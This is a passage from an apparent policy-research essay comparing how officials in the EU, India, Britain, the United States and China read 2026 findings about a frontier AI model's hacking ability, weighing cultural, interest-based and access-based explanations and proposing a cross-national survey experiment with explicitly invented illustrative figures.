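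Closer contact may also reduce alarm. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. A commentator was surprised, because people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory seem much more divided. An access explanation therefore predicts that people who test AI systems and people who read the results will differ, but not which group will be more alarmed.

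The limited interview data in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) fit a division between the centre of the AI industry and everywhere else better than one between East and West. People who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion. But several participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, and one contrasted them with the mindset of Silicon Valley.

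### Three comparisons from 2026

Each of the following pairs shares something that one explanation considers decisive.

| Pair | Culture predicts | Interest predicts | Access predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | Different readings | Similar readings, because both mostly buy frontier AI | Similar readings until one of them can test the models |
| Britain and the EU | Similar readings | Similar readings, because both mostly buy frontier AI | Different readings in April, when only Britain could test Mythos |
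| United States and China | Different readings | Each side fears the other's models more than its own | Different readings, because only the Americans had Mythos |

#### The EU and India

Although EU officials begin with rights and common rules and Indian officials with development, both treated their lack of access to Mythos as a problem of sovereignty. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), published the day after the American export order, had the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, as saying in the summer that "we cannot wait" for access to Anthropic's programme. Indian officials also wanted faster work on India's own frontier models.

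This similarity is evidence against the cultural explanation. Both could be drawing on traditions of avoiding dependence, but officials in almost any dependent country can find such a tradition in its history, which makes it hard to distinguish the influence of tradition from that of interest.

The timing helps to separate interest from access. If officials wanted sovereignty only because they lacked Mythos, they should have stopped pursuing it once they had the model. Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations had Mythos by early June. This did not satisfy Indian officials, and the American order nine days after they confirmed the news showed why. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September, but EU leaders still spent much of their November meeting on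 computing power. That the concern continued after access was granted favours interest as the explanation, because a buyer with access can still lose it. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, wrote that India's infrastructure would be only as secure as "a foreign corporation's goodwill".

Indian companies followed their interests even where India's conflict with China might have deterred them. The two countries fought a border war in 1962 and still dispute the border. Yet Gupta reports that Indian companies were considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which are cheap and can run on computers in India.

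Culture may still help to explain what the EU and India did next. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office responded to the summer's hacking incidents by sending the developers formal questions, and Henna Virkkunen promised "all necessary steps" to make companies obey the AI Act. Indian officials mostly negotiated for access and told organisations to repair their software. This difference fits Jasanoff's idea that governments rely on familiar institutions, but a simpler explanation is that the EU, unlike India, already had an AI law.

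#### Britain and the EU

Britain belonged to the EU until 2020 and shares much of its approach to regulating technology. The main difference in April was that Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos. Farrell reports that two days after the institute published its results, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk and what they should do. European officials also took the hacking danger seriously, but several worried about who controlled the model as well. This roughly fits the access explanation, since officials who have tested a model can say more about what it does.

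However, Britain had access partly because it had spent years making itself useful to developers. Farrell explains that the institute could pay technical experts twice the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending. The EU's AI Office had still not filled the lead scientific adviser post it advertised in late 2024. A government that puts so much effort into testing is probably already worried, so concern may have led to access rather than the reverse.

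Britain and the EU also provide some of the best evidence for political culture as an explanation. In 2005 Jasanoff described British regulators as leaving hard cases to expert bodies and German regulators as relying on clear laws. By 2026 Britain had an expert institute with no power over developers, while the EU had a powerful law and too few experts. She wrote long before either government had considered frontier models, so she could not have fitted her account to the outcome. But Germany is only one of 27 EU members, and a match in only two cases could easily be a coincidence.

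ENISA's work on Mythos 5 could provide a better test. If its specialists reach the same conclusions as Britain's, access probably explained much of the difference in April. If they run similar tests and still judge the danger differently, something other than access must explain the disagreement.

#### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials each judged hacking ability partly by who held it. The June order kept Anthropic's newest models from foreigners, and the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) indicates that officials relaxed it first for American users. Chinese officials reportedly feared Mythos as a weapon, while a Chinese commentator celebrated GLM-5.3 for beating Mythos 5 on a test about software flaws. The Chinese evidence is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and a commentator.

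Officials with very different political traditions, and very different access to Mythos, showed the same bias towards their own side, which favours interest over culture and access as an explanation. Interest can also explain why their policies differed, because a leader has an advantage to protect, while a challenger can win users by giving its models away. But American officials used export law, which sorts people by nationality whatever the officials believe, so the law could have produced their apparent bias. The same bias would also appear if officials in both capitals shared a strategic culture that treats one side's gain as the other's loss.

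Citizens show a similar pattern. Of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the United States and China were the only ones where people did not prefer international rules for AI to national ones. The two countries have little in common politically, but they are the leading AI powers.

Interest explains differences over loss of control less well. A system that nobody could stop would harm both a leader and a challenger, yet in September Chinese regulators took the danger more seriously than Trump did. The Communist Party's determination to stay in control might explain the Chinese position. The American position looks more like party politics, because Biden's order had covered the danger.

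These comparisons suggest that interest best explains what officials concluded about who should have powerful models. Political culture and existing institutions seem to matter more for which tools governments used. But three pairs are a small sample, and the members of each pair differ in many ways that nobody can control for.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given officials or experts in several countries the same AI finding and compared how they interpreted it. The closest studies each lack something important.

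*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts on the same 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if current practices continued, where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But the paper reports results for the whole group, not by country. It also used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. This helps find a consensus, but the first-round answers would be more informative for a test of culture because later revisions could erase the national differences it needs to measure.

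Other researchers have questioned officials, but only in one country at a time. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an experiment with 117 British members of parliament on the dangers of automating nuclear weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment covered several countries, but it asked citizens about proposed rules rather than officials about a test result.

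### An experiment to separate the three explanations

Researchers could recruit about 200 officials and government advisers in each country. Before learning about the finding, each participant would answer questions about older beliefs, such as whether one country's gain is usually another's loss and how far they trust experts and companies.

Researchers would then tell every official that a model broke into a defended network in 6 of 10 attempts. They would tell a random half that the developer was a company from their own country, and the other half that it was a company from a rival country. Within each group, a random half would spend a day testing the model and reading the full records, while the rest read a one-page summary. The researchers could use the same real model for both groups and disguise its identity, as long as they told participants the truth afterwards. Each official would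 then estimate the chance that such a model causes more than $10 billion of damage within two years, and recommend a response.

The table gives invented average estimates for two countries.

| Version of the finding | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic model, summary only | 20% | 30% |
| Domestic model, tested | 28% | 38% |
| Rival's model, summary only | 35% | 45% |
| Rival's model, tested | 43% | 53% |

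In these figures, interest accounts for the 15 percentage points that a rival developer adds to worry in both countries, and access accounts for the 8 points that testing the model adds. Officials in Country B remain 10 points more worried whichever version they see.

The remaining 10 points could reflect culture, but they could also reflect differences in the countries' ruling parties, laws or exposure to hackers. If the gap mostly disappears when researchers compare officials who gave the same answers to the opening questions about trust and rivalry, those beliefs probably account for it. To call the beliefs cultural, researchers would also have to show that they are widely shared and survive a change of government.

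If individual estimates typically fall about 25 points from the average, researchers would need roughly 200 officials per country, with 100 shown a domestic model and 100 a rival's, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups. Recruiting that many would be difficult. The experiment with British members of parliament depended on a polling company that could reach them, and similar panels are scarce in other countries. Because the sample in that experiment was small, the researchers showed each member several versions of the scenario so they could compare that person's answers with one another.

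Citizens might be able to replace officials in part of the study. *Out of the Loop Again* cites a review of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites and the public generally respond to the same information in the same way. But researchers have found larger gaps between the two groups on nuclear weapons, and frontier AI may be similar. Most citizens would also learn little from a day with a frontier model and its test records.

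The experiment could vary who built the model, but it could not change a country's actual position, such as India's as a buyer of AI or the United States' as the leading AI power. To see how such a change affects officials, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a real shift, such as a Chinese company overtaking its American rivals.
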